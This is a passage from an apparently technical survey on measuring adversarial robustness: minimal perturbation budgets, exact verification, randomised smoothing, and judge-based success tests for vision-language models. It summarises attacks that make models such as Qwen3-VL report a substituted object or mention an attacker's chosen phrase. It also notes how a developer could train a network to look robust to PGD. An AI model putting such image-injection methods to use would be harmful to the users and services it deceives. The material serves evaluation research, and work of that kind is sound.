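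Individual errors were often much larger than the average. In many cases the exact minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result, so the result was 43% to 67% above the true minimum. The errors also tended to occur together. For one image of a 9, the exact minima were 21% to 47% below the attack's results across the target digits. Taking the smallest result over all targets therefore doesn't reliably remove the error.

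Carlini, Katz and colleagues traced the worst cases to gradients that initially pointed away from the nearest adversarial example. The attack found the minimum if it started with a small step in the right direction, but starting with a random step didn't help much.

Comparisons between models can be accurate even when the attack overestimates each distance. In the 35 cases that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the mean exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack gave means of 0.042 and 0.18, a factor of 4.3. It overestimated by a similar proportion on both networks, so the error almost cancelled out in the ratio. The comparison would be less accurate for a defence that makes gradients misleading, because the attack would then overestimate more on the defended model.

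#### Misses near the budget

As an image's true minimum approaches the budget, fewer random starts lead PGD to an adversarial example. Tjeng and colleagues use the term "basin of attraction" for the set of starting points that lead to a given adversarial example.

They determined the exact error of four MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained for a different budget. The last column below is the share of images that the network classified correctly at first and that had an adversarial example within the budget, but on which PGD found none:

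| Budget (scale 0 to 1) | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The larger budget is only part of the explanation. Even among images with the same true minimum, PGD did worse on the networks trained for larger budgets, which suggests that the training itself made adversarial examples harder to find.

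A developer could exploit this by training a network so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the test budget. PGD would miss many of them, and the network would look robust. Suppose 30% of the images have minima between 7/255 and 8/255, and the attack overshoots each minimum by 15%. These images would all appear to need more than 8/255, so the reported success rate at 8/255 would be 30 percentage points too low. The reported distances would be only 15% too high, and their clustering just above 8/255 would give the evaluator a reason to look more closely.

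Some existing networks have adversarial examples that PGD struggles to find. SoundnessBench, one set of tasks in the competition, includes such examples by design to catch faulty verifiers. Every task has an adversarial example, so any claimed proof of robustness must be wrong.

### Distributions of critical epsilon

Bosman and colleagues computed near-exact values of the critical epsilon for sets of images. The critical epsilon is the largest budget at which the label provably stays correct. In theory it equals the minimal epsilon, but on a grid of budgets it lies one step below the smallest budget at which an adversarial example exists.

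The experiments used 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training. The inputs were 100 training images and 100 test images, excluding any that a network misclassified. The grid had 200 budgets from 0.001 to 0.399, and each verification query had a one-hour time limit.

Because some queries take seconds and others never finish, they test several budgets in parallel. With two queries, the search splits the remaining range into three parts. If the smaller budget yields an adversarial example, the larger one must too, so the program cancels that query. If it proves the larger budget safe, it cancels the smaller one. On the training images, the methods compared like this:

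| Queries in parallel | Average queries per image | Average processor time | Average waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary bisection) | 12.7 | 2.8 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 2 | 11.8 | 3.5 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 8 | 28.5 | 7.6 hours | 1.2 hours |

All versions found the same critical values. Sixteen parallel queries were slower than eight, probably because each had less memory.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. If this held generally, an evaluator could estimate the whole robustness curve from a modest number of exact values. The evidence is limited because a test on at most 100 images per set can miss moderate departures from a log-normal distribution. Most of the networks with adversarial training also did not fit, so such estimates are least reliable for the models whose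 robustness matters most.

The values did not differ significantly between training and test images, but they depended on the network as well as the image. The average rank correlation between pairs of networks was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, so an image that is easy to attack on one network may be much harder to attack on another.

#### Where the interval stays wide

For larger networks, Bosman and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, which also won the 2025 competition, with an hour on graphics processors for each query. They report the average gap between the largest budget proved safe and the smallest with a known adversarial example. Converted to pixel levels, some of the results on test images are:

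| Data and network | Training | Images with no finished query | Average gap (in 1/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | ordinary | 0% | 3.1 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | adversarial | 0% | 9.4 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | ordinary | 0% | 4.1 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | adversarial | 0% | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | ordinary | 21.9% | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | adversarial | 47.2% | 11.7 |

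The averages leave out images with no finished query. After adversarial training, the average gap on traffic signs and CIFAR-10 is wider than the 8/255 budget that RobustBench uses. Most of the unfinished queries that widen the gap are close to the true threshold. PGD is also least reliable there, so the last part of the interval is the hardest to narrow from either side.

### Randomised smoothing

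Randomised smoothing gives certificates for networks that are too large for exact verification. It replaces the network with a smoothed classifier, which adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, give the certified l2 radius as

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. The value p₁ is a lower bound, at the chosen confidence level, on the probability of the most common label, and p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of the second most common label. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.32.

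The guarantee holds with the chosen confidence, and only for the smoothed classifier. An attack on the original network can't give the upper end of the interval, because that network is a different model.

The radius is usually well below the distance that an attack finds. The formula uses only the label probabilities at one image, so the radius must hold for every classifier with those probabilities, including the least robust. Sampling lowers it further. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, p₁ can be no higher than about 0.9947 at 99.5% confidence. With two classes and σ = 0.25, this limits the radius to 0.64, however robust the classifier is. Using 100,000 copies would raise the limit only to 0.97.

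Cullen and colleagues also use certificates to improve attacks. While the label is still correct, their attack takes steps longer than the certified radius, since no adversarial example can lie closer. Once the label is wrong, the attack computes a certified radius for the wrong label and moves back towards the original image within that radius, so the label stays wrong. This reduced the median perturbation by more than 10% compared with similar attacks.

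### Convergence tests

Without a proof, an evaluator can check whether more computation would lower the reported budget. The simplest test is to keep doubling the number of steps until the distances stop falling. If the median is 9.0/255 after 100 steps, 7.6/255 after 200, 7.1/255 after 400 and 7.0/255 after 800, the last doubling lowered it by only 1.4%. The evaluator should also look at individual images, because the median can be steady while a few distances are still falling quickly.

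Restarts need a separate test. If a random start has probability p of landing in a basin of attraction, n independent starts find an adversarial example with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1%, at least one of ten starts succeeds only 9.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeds 63% of the time, so a result that doesn't change between one restart and ten is weak evidence. If all n starts fail, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n. For the vision transformers in the 2025 competition, the benchmark's designers removed every image on which PGD succeeded within 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each and left the rest for the verifiers to decide. Even 1,000 failures don't exclude a p of 0.2%.

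In both tests, the distance can also converge to the wrong value. An attack stuck in a local minimum returns the same distance however long it runs, and random steps did little to help in the attack that Carlini, Katz and colleagues studied. The evaluator should therefore try different kinds of starting points, such as images of other classes or perturbations that worked on a similar model, and compare the result with the attack frontier.

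The evaluator can also calibrate the attack by applying the same defence to a network small enough for a complete verifier and measuring how far the attack overshoots the true minimum there. If it overshoots by 40%, the evaluator needs a better attack before relying on the distances for the full-size model. A small error is less informative, because the larger network's gradients may be harder to follow.

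## How do the choice of target and the test for success change the result?

The smallest successful budget also depends on what the evaluator counts as a success. With an image classifier, success can mean any wrong label or one particular wrong label. With a model that answers in sentences, the evaluator also has to decide which sentences count as a success.

### One minimal epsilon per target

An image from a dataset with K classes has K − 1 targeted minimal epsilons, one for each wrong class, and its untargeted minimal epsilon is the smallest of them.

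Suppose the smallest budgets at which a targeted attack succeeds on a CIFAR-10 picture of a cat are, in units of 1/255: dog 3, deer 6, frog 7, bird 8, horse 9, truck 12, aeroplane 14, car 15 and ship 16. At a budget of 8/255, an ideal untargeted attack succeeds, an ideal attack aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class succeeds four times in nine, and any attack aimed at "ship" fails.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner distinguish three ways of choosing the target:

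- Best case: attack every wrong class and report the easiest.
- Average case: pick a wrong class at random.
- Worst case: attack every wrong class and report the hardest.

The terms "best case", "average case" and "worst case" are defined from the attacker's point of view. For the cat, the best case is 3/255, the average case is 10/255 and the worst case is 16/255. The best case is also the untargeted value, and Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate way to find it.

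The mean l2 distances that their attack found show how far apart the three can be:

| Dataset | Best case | Average case | Worst case | Worst divided by best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 6.9 |

The gap between the best and worst cases is widest on ImageNet, probably because some of its thousand classes are very similar to the correct one and others are very different. The gap is even wider under l0, where the attack changes 48 pixels in the best case and 5,200 in the worst.

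#### What one choice of target conceals

A best-case figure measures how easily a model makes some mistake, but the easiest mistake may be harmless, such as confusing two breeds of dog. A worst-case figure measures how large a perturbation is needed to force any label the attacker likes, so a model can do well on it and still make other mistakes easily.

The choice of target also affects how strong an attack looks. On CIFAR-10, the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 99% of images in the best case, 51% in the average case and 1% in the worst case. Its iterative version succeeded on every image in all three cases. Best-case success rates alone would show almost no difference between the two attacks.

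The choice of target can also change the measured benefit of a defence. Defensive distillation raised the mean l2 distance on MNIST by 25% in the best case (from 1.36 to 1.7) but by only 12% in the worst case (from 2.60 to 2.9).

Averaging only over successful attacks can even make harder targets seem to need smaller changes. With one of the loss functions that Carlini and Wagner rejected, the mean distance on MNIST was 4.55 in the best case, 3.22 in the average case and 2.93 in the worst case. The attack succeeded on 80%, 44% and 18% of images respectively, and each mean leaves out the failures.

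#### The cost of searching every target

If one search takes ten attack runs, searching all nine wrong classes takes 90 runs per CIFAR-10 image. An ImageNet image has 999 wrong classes and would need 9,990 runs.

Carlini and Wagner reduced computation on ImageNet by sampling 100 target classes. A random sample of this size has a 10% chance of including the easiest class. On average, the easiest class in the sample is about the tenth easiest overall, so sampling tends to overestimate the best-case perturbation size and underestimate the worst-case size.

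Evaluators can avoid most of the runs without sampling targets. For the best case, they search the first target fully and then run each other target once, one level below the smallest budget found so far. Only a target that succeeds there can lower the answer and needs a further search. If the targets come in random order, this takes about 36 runs on average for nine classes and about 1,070 for 999. The same shortcut works in reverse for the worst case, but the average case needs a full search for every target it includes. With the shortcut, however, a single false failure can eliminate the easiest class.

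### Targeted and untargeted medians in 2019

Brendel and colleagues ran their boundary-following attack both ways on six networks. The networks are old, but few evaluations report the two medians side by side. These are the l2 results:

| Network | Untargeted median | Targeted median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained by Mądry and colleagues | 1.15 | 1.70 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 1.62 | 2.31 | 1.4 |
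| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.07 | 2.05 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, trained by Mądry and colleagues | 0.72 | 1.16 | 1.6 |
| Small ImageNet pictures, logit pairing | 0.09 | 0.51 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.13 | 0.40 | 3.1 |

The ratio between the median smallest perturbations for targeted and untargeted attacks varies too much for an evaluator to estimate one median from the other. The choice of target can also change how models rank. Among the MNIST networks, fooling the one by Mądry and colleagues takes a larger perturbation than fooling the distilled network when any wrong digit counts as success, but a smaller one when the attacker wants a particular digit.

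For l∞, Brendel and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed budget. They chose the budget separately for each network and type of attack so that the best attack would leave roughly 50% accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 network, their attack left 57.0% accuracy in the untargeted test and 37.6% in the targeted one. The targeted attack left lower accuracy despite being no easier, because its budget was 0.06, twice the untargeted budget of 0.03.

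### Success without labels

A vision-language model has no fixed list of labels, so evaluators need another way to recognise a success. They usually ask the model to describe the altered image, then have a second language model, the judge, compare this description with one of the original or target image.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested four open models this way on 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of ImageNet pictures. Their attack uses gradients only from the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns the picture into numbers, and runs for 50 steps. A small language model then answers "true" or "false" to whether two one-sentence descriptions have the same main idea, object or action. The budgets of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 correspond to about 13, 26 and 51 levels out of 255. The success rates are means over four runs:

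| Model | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.10 | Targeted, 0.20 | Untargeted, 0.05 | Untargeted, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The models look almost equally fragile in the untargeted test, but their fragility seems to vary widely in the targeted one. Larger budgets add little, except for Qwen's targeted results. The small drops for Phi and Granite are within the spread between runs.

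The targeted attack has no finite median in these data because no model reaches 50% success at any budget, which leaves more than half of the examples censored. The median could be above 0.20, or the attack could have missed smaller changes that work. More than 90% of the untargeted attacks succeed at the smallest budget, so their medians are below 0.05, but the exact values are unknown. Lower quantiles of the targeted results can still be useful. A quarter of the attacks succeed by 0.05 on Granite and FastVLM and by 0.20 on Qwen, but fewer than 5% succeed on Phi at any budget.

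Zini and colleagues interpret Phi's results as high robustness to targeted attacks. This is doubtful, because untargeted attacks easily disturb the same encoder and quadrupling the budget didn't help the targeted attack at all. It seems more likely that the targeted attack gets stuck for a reason unrelated to the budget.

#### Disturbing an answer and controlling it

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, measured both kinds of success on the same answers. They wanted vision-language models to mention a chosen phrase, such as a web address, and used a budget of 16/255. Across 6,615 pairs of answers to clean and altered images, they found:

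- 66.4% differed according to a program that compares the text;
- 46.6% differed substantially or completely according to a language-model judge;
- 0.756% (50 answers) contained anything related to the target;
- 0.030% (two answers) contained the target phrase word for word or nearly so.

The same attack therefore succeeds on two thirds of the pairs or on almost none, depending on the test. BLIP-2 supplied a third of the pairs and its answers never changed, so the overall rate of 66.4% means that almost all of the other models' answers changed.

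### Partial and full replacement

*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* uses a graded test to show the outcomes between disturbing an answer and controlling it. In the main experiment, the attack TokRA has full access to Qwen3-VL and is tested on 469 pairs of photographs. TokRA changes the source photograph in each pair so that the internal representation passed to the language model resembles the target photograph's at each position.

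The evaluators then ask four questions about the altered picture, each in a new conversation:

1. What is the main object?
2. What does the picture show, in one sentence?
3. Is there a [target] in the picture?
4. Is there a [source] in the picture?

Full replacement requires the model to name the target, confirm that the target is present and deny that the source is present. All four answers must be readable, but the content of the one-sentence description doesn't count, because the model can choose what to present as the main object. If the model confirms that the target is present but fails to name it or to deny that the source is present, the result counts as partial replacement.

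| Budget (in 1/255) | Target's presence confirmed | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

At a budget of 2/255, the success rate is four times as high under the looser test, confirming the target, as under full replacement. The median smallest successful budgets differ by only about a factor of two, at roughly 2.7/255 for confirming the target and 5.8/255 for full replacement, by linear interpolation between the measured points.

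The attack probably didn't cause some of the successes on the looser test. Another attack in the same experiment, PA-Attack, almost never made the model name the target, yet at 1/255 the model confirmed the target's presence in 8.1% of pairs. Some pictures may already contain the target, or the model may tend to answer yes. For these pairs, the minimal epsilon under this test could be zero.

#### Two attacks under the same test

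The experiment also includes an output-text attack, which alters the image until the model's most likely answer to one question is the target word. Its full-replacement rate stays near 24% as the perturbation budget increases from 4/255 to 16/255, while TokRA's rises from 38.2% to 72%.

*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* attributes the plateau to the output-text attack's loss, which rewards naming the target but not removing the source. The stopping rule may also contribute. The attack ends as soon as the target word is the most likely answer, which is a much easier test than the one the evaluators apply afterwards. Once the budget is large enough for the attack to pass this easier test, the attack does not need a larger one.

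The question also affects which attack looks stronger. At a budget of 4/255, the output-text attack does better than TokRA at making the model name the target, which it optimises for, but worse on the other three questions.

#### Video

TokRA needs even smaller changes on video. On 128 pairs of five-second clips, it achieved full replacement in 35.9% of pairs at 1/255 and 63.3% at 2/255. On photographs, it almost never succeeded at 1/255. However, the clips come from a different dataset, so the difference may not be due entirely to video. The attack also assumes that the model samples exactly the frames the attacker altered.

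### The budget belongs to a model, an attack and a test

A reported minimal epsilon therefore describes a triple of model, attack and test. The results on Qwen3-VL show how much the last two matter:

| Input | Attack | Test | Median budget (in 1/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | TokRA | target confirmed | between 2 and 4 |
| Photographs | TokRA | full replacement | between 4 and 8 |
| Photographs | TokRA, using three of its four sets of features | full replacement | at most 4 |
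| Photographs | Output-text attack | target confirmed | at most 4 |
| Photographs | Output-text attack | full replacement | above 16, or not found |
| Video | TokRA | full replacement | between 1 and 2 |

The third row comes from an experiment at 4/255 that varied which features the attack matches. Leaving out one of the four feature sets raised the full-replacement rate from 38.2% to 50.1%, so the main version of TokRA is not the strongest tested.

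On Qwen2.5-VL, TokRA achieved full replacement in 66.1% of pairs at 8/255. The attack by Zini and colleagues reached 25.0% at about 51/255 (0.20) on a smaller model from the same family, even though its test for success was less demanding. The picture pairs also differ, but a gap this large suggests that many of the censored examples in Zini and colleagues' study have thresholds well below 0.20.

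It is easier to predict how two tests will rank by true minimal epsilon. If every success under a strict test also counts under a loose one, the strict test's value can't be smaller. The earlier rule for targets is a special case, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one.

### Where to set the similarity threshold

Many evaluations of vision-language models use a judge that scores the similarity of two descriptions from 0 to 1, so they need a cut-off for success. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) requires a score of at least 0.5, while *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) accepts 0.3. In the scoring instructions in *Beyond Random Starts*, scores from 0.3 to 0.5 mean that two descriptions share a general theme but are not highly similar. A cut-off of 0.3 can therefore count an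 attack as successful when the model describes something merely related to the target.

In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) used open models to develop an attack, then tested it on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. With a cut-off of 0.5, the average success rate across the three models on 100 pairs was 4.0% at a budget of 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. With a cut-off of 0.3, it was 84.7% at 16/255, on 1,000 pairs. At 16/255, lowering the cut-off thus raised the success rate at least as much as doubling the budget did.

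The same cut-off can also mean different things for different models. At 0.3, three weak attacks succeeded on 54% to 68% of pairs against Gemma 3 27B but on at most 11% against five other open models. The attacks' mean similarity scores were about 0.26 on Gemma and 0.02 to 0.07 on the other models. Gemma's descriptions may resemble one another more, which would put many failed attacks close to the cut-off. Yuan and colleagues also count how many keywords from the target image appear in the answer. This avoids the similarity score but still requires choosing whether success means matching any keyword, most of them or all of them.

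### Noise in the judge and the answers

The measured success rate can depend on the judge even when the cut-off is the same. *Beyond Random Starts* used two language models as judges to score the same descriptions of attacked images. Their scores were closely correlated (0.94), but one judge scored 0.116 higher on average. At a cut-off of 0.5, this changed the attack's success rate from 72.6% to 82.4%. The improvement from a better starting point varied less between judges, at 3.7 percentage points with one and 2.9 with the other.

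*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. It compares language-model judges with 6,642 human labels of chatbot replies, mostly obtained with attacks, to harmful requests, and finds that the judges' accuracy was often close to chance. Judging harm is a different task from comparing descriptions, so these error rates don't apply there. But the study also found that attacks that try many samples accumulate false positives from the judge. A search over budgets also creates many chances for a false positive.

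Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 5% of failed attacks, independently each time. The earlier search for a threshold of 22/255 included seven runs below that budget. The chance of at least one false success among them is

1 − 0.95⁷ = 30%.

A false success makes the reported budget too low, so with a noisy judge the result is no longer a reliable upper bound.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of positive verdicts that people confirm. For example, a rate of 60% and a precision of 80% give a corrected rate of 48%. This doesn't work for a list of minimal budgets, because the evaluator doesn't know which entries are wrong. However, the search for each input ends with only one successful answer, which people or a second judge can check. If they reject it, the search can resume at a larger budget.

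If the attacked model samples its answers at random, it adds its own noise to the result. Always choosing the most likely next word removes most of this noise on a local model, and *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* does this. Commercial services may not offer the same control. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) uses deterministic settings for its local models but notes that the interfaces of its closed models provide no seed for reproducing an answer.

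When a model's answers vary, the evaluator can repeat the question, as with a randomised classifier, and count an attack as successful only if it works on a majority of attempts. If the test requires at least three successes in five attempts, an image that fools the model on 10% of attempts passes only 0.9% of the time, and one that fools it on 90% of attempts passes 99% of the time.

### Fixing the test before the search

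An evaluator who chooses the cut-off after seeing the results can move the success rate by 20 points or more without changing a single image. It is safer to settle the test first:

1. Write down what the attacker needs. Hiding an object from a content filter requires only that the model fail to report it, while passing off one object as another requires full replacement.
2. Run the test on unaltered images. Descriptions of the source should fail a targeted test, and descriptions of the real target should pass.
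3. Have people label some answers from a trial attack, including partial replacements, and choose the cut-off that agrees with them best. Check it on answers that played no part in the choice.
4. Fix the judge, its instructions, the way the model generates answers and the number of repeats.

The rules should cover borderline wording too. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* accepts plurals, spelling variants and clear synonyms of the target's name, but rejects narrower terms and broader ones, such as "animal" when the target is a dog.

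The type of search determines how easily the evaluator can apply a different test for success later. If the attack doesn't use the test and runs at every budget on a fixed grid, the evaluator can save the altered images and answers and rescore them under any definition of success. With bisection, a stricter test may reject a success that led the search to lower budgets, and the evaluator then has to run new attacks at higher budgets.

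## What does a success rate at one budget hide?

A success rate at one budget is a single point on the robustness curve, and very different curves can pass through that point. Suppose the smallest successful budgets for ten images, in units of 1/255, are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12, 14 and 20 on Model A, as in the first section, and 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 and 9 on Model B. At 8/255, an ideal attack succeeds on 60% of the images against either model. At 6/255, it succeeds on 50% against Model A and none against Model B. At 9/255, it succeeds on 70% against Model A and all of them against Model B.

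### Curves that cross

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) calls the choice of ε and of the norm "somewhat arbitrary" and proposes plotting robustness as a function of ε instead. In one example, a parabola separates two classes, and every data point lies at an l2 distance of exactly 1 from it. The l2 success rate is 0% at every budget below 1 and 100% from 1 upwards, so evaluators who chose 0.9 and 1.1 would report opposite results. Under l1 and l∞, the same points lie at varying distances, and the curve climbs in steps.

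Testing at several budgets does not fully solve the problem. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove that for any two finite sets of budgets with no budget in common, there are two classifiers such that one has the lower error at every budget in the first set and the higher error at every budget in the second.

The construction needs only points on a line. Let classifier L put its boundary at 0 and classifier R at 20, with everything to the left of the boundary in class 0 and everything to the right in class 1. The data consist of seven equally likely points. Four belong to class 0, two at −3 and two at −7, and three belong to class 1, one at 21 and two at 25. Both classifiers label all seven correctly. For budgets up to 20, L can fail only on the class 0 points and R only on the class 1 points, so whoever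 places the points can shape the two curves independently:

| Budget | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on which L fails | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Points on which R fails | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

L is more robust at budgets 2 and 6, and R is more robust at budgets 4 and 8. Adding more points would make the ranking alternate over any number of budgets.

#### Five CIFAR-10 networks

Real networks need not behave like this, but Risse and colleagues also found crossings between published ones. They attacked five small networks with PGD on the full CIFAR-10 test set and measured robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy:

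| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Robust loss | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Margin regularisation for l1 and l∞ together | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training here is the method of Mądry and colleagues, and the robust-loss method trains on a provable bound. Among the four defended networks, the adversarially trained one is the most robust at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. The robust-loss network rises from third to first over the same range. The two networks' curves cross at about 2/255, if we interpolate linearly between the measured values.

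False failures could explain the 19-percentage-point gap at 8/255 only if PGD missed adversarial examples on many more images for the robust-loss network than for the adversarially trained one.

Papers in 2019 and 2020 rarely reported enough budgets to reveal a crossing. Risse and colleagues examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three large machine-learning conferences in those years. Twelve gave results for a single budget, five for two or more, and five for an extensive range. Three of the last five analysed randomised smoothing, which produces a radius for each input anyway.

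#### The crossing with ordinary networks

Ordinary accuracy is robust accuracy at a budget of zero. If robust training lowers ordinary accuracy, the defended network is less accurate than the undefended one at zero and overtakes it at some larger budget. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, suggest interpreting the trade-off between accuracy and robustness this way, with each model most robust at a different budget.

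*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 184 defended models from RobustBench with that of ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture. Only two of the defended models were more accurate on clean images, each by about 0.4 percentage points. CIFAR-10 models on the 8/255 leaderboard were on average 7.6 points less accurate than the ordinary networks. Since ordinary networks lose almost all their accuracy by 8/255, the defended model must become the more accurate one at some smaller budget in nearly all of these pairs.

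### How much do rankings change?

A leaderboard's ranking of defended models can depend on the budget it uses. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet defences at ten budgets and ranked the models at each budget. Across the range, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five ranks under l2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under l∞.

The l2 result probably overstates the problem for a leaderboard that admits only models trained for its own norm. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, four were trained for l2 alone, one for l1, l2 and l∞ together, and twelve for l∞. One of the crossings that Scionis and colleagues plot is between a network by Wang, trained for l∞, and the one by Maini, trained for all three norms. At an l2 budget of 0.5, Wang's network has a robust accuracy of 71.1% and Maini's has 58.9%, but Maini's is ahead at larger budgets.

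The ImageNet result is harder to dismiss, because all ten networks were trained for l∞ robustness. But ranks can change with little change in robustness. At 4/255, the top three networks have robust accuracies of 53.9%, 53.8% and 53.0% on 1,000 images, so first and second place differ by one image.

Scionis and colleagues also found only one l∞ pair, again on ImageNet, that switched order above the reference budget. The leading network was 8.7 points ahead at 4/255 but fell behind at larger budgets. The other l∞ rank changes must therefore occur mostly at smaller budgets. An evaluator who worries about attackers slightly stronger than the standard limit has less reason to distrust the l∞ leaderboard than one who worries about weaker attackers.

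Two networks can also have nearly the same robust accuracy at one budget but differ at others. Two l2-trained CIFAR-10 networks, one by Augustin and one by Sehwag, have robust accuracies of 73.4% and 73.3% at an l2 budget of 0.5. Over all budgets, the smallest perturbation found is on average about 5% larger for Sehwag's network.

#### Changing the norm

A fixed-budget result also depends on its norm. Göpfert and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve of success rate against budget. The factor depends on the classifier's weights, so two classifiers' curves can stretch by different amounts and cross where they didn't before.

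Suppose linear classifier P has weights (1, 0) and linear classifier Q has weights (1, 1). By the dual-norm formula, an image's l2 and l∞ distances to the decision boundary are equal for P, while for Q the l2 distance is √2 times the l∞ distance. If two images lie at l∞ distances of 4 and 10 from P's boundary and 3 and 6 from Q's, P is at least as robust as Q at every l∞ budget. In l2, P's distances are still 4 and 10, but Q's are about 4.2 and 8.5, so Q is more robust at an l2 budget of 4.1 and P is more robust at 9.

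A neural network's robustness can differ far more between norms. Scionis and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network by Gowal that has a robust accuracy of 66.5% at an l∞ budget of 8/255 but only 9.1% at an l1 budget of 12. An l1-trained network by Jiang has a robust accuracy of 35.5% at the same l∞ budget and 52.0% at the same l1 budget.

### Robustness that ends at the training budget

A network trained for one budget may be much less robust just above it. If the smallest successful perturbation is between 8/255 and 9/255 for 30% of the test images, a robust accuracy of 70% at 8/255 drops to 40% at 9/255. Testing only at 8/255 would miss this drop.

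Risse and colleagues looked for this effect in networks trained with margin regularisation and adversarial training. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, the training budget was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and both curves changed slope at about that budget. The researchers report no such change for networks trained on traffic signs or CIFAR-10.

If the curve of attack success against perturbation budget bends at the training budget, the defence may have overfitted to that budget. Training can achieve a low robust error by moving the decision boundary until its distance from the data points just exceeds the budget, and moving it further does not lower that error. A bend alone does not prove that this happened, since a successful defence should fail less often within its training budget than beyond it. The steepness of the curve after the bend matters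 more, especially if the attacker's true limit is uncertain. Plotting the curve can expose overfitting, although, as Risse and colleagues note, it does not prevent it.

### Saturation near 0% and 100%

A fixed-budget test can't distinguish between models if its budget is above or below all of their smallest successful perturbations. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network above has a robust error of 0.99 at 4/255 and 1.00 at 8/255. If a defence raised the smallest successful perturbation for every input to such a network from 1/255 to 3/255, the attacker would need three times the perturbation, but the success rate at 8/255 would still be 100%.

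Three of the CIFAR-10 networks in the study by Scionis and colleagues have a robust accuracy of 0.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255, but the average size of their smallest successful perturbations differs widely. One of two networks that Zhong trained to resist l0 attacks has an average about ten times that of a network by Stutz.

When an attack succeeds on almost every image, a few images can decide which network ranks as more robust. At an l2 budget of 3.0 on ImageNet, AutoAttack left a network by Wong with a robust accuracy of 2.6% and one by Salman with 2.2%, a difference of four images in 1,000. Salman's network ranks lower at this budget even though it is more robust over the whole curve of accuracy against budget.

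Comparisons between attacks can saturate too. Liang and colleagues examined a budget of 0.5 that earlier work had set for perceptual distance, which compares the features a pretrained network computes for two images. They found a successful change well below 0.5 for each of 85 pictures from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, so an effective attack should succeed on practically every image at that budget. On the full validation set, their own attack had a success rate of 100%, while three existing attacks using the same loss had rates of 97.0%, 56.8% and 38.5%. These differences help compare the attacks, but an evaluator who used one of the weaker attacks could easily mistake its failures for robustness in the model.

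### Choosing the budget where methods differ most

Away from the extremes, the size of a reported improvement depends on how steep the curve is at the chosen budget. Suppose a defence raises each of Model A's ten minimal values by 25%:

| Budget (in 1/255) | 4 | 7 | 8 | 25 |
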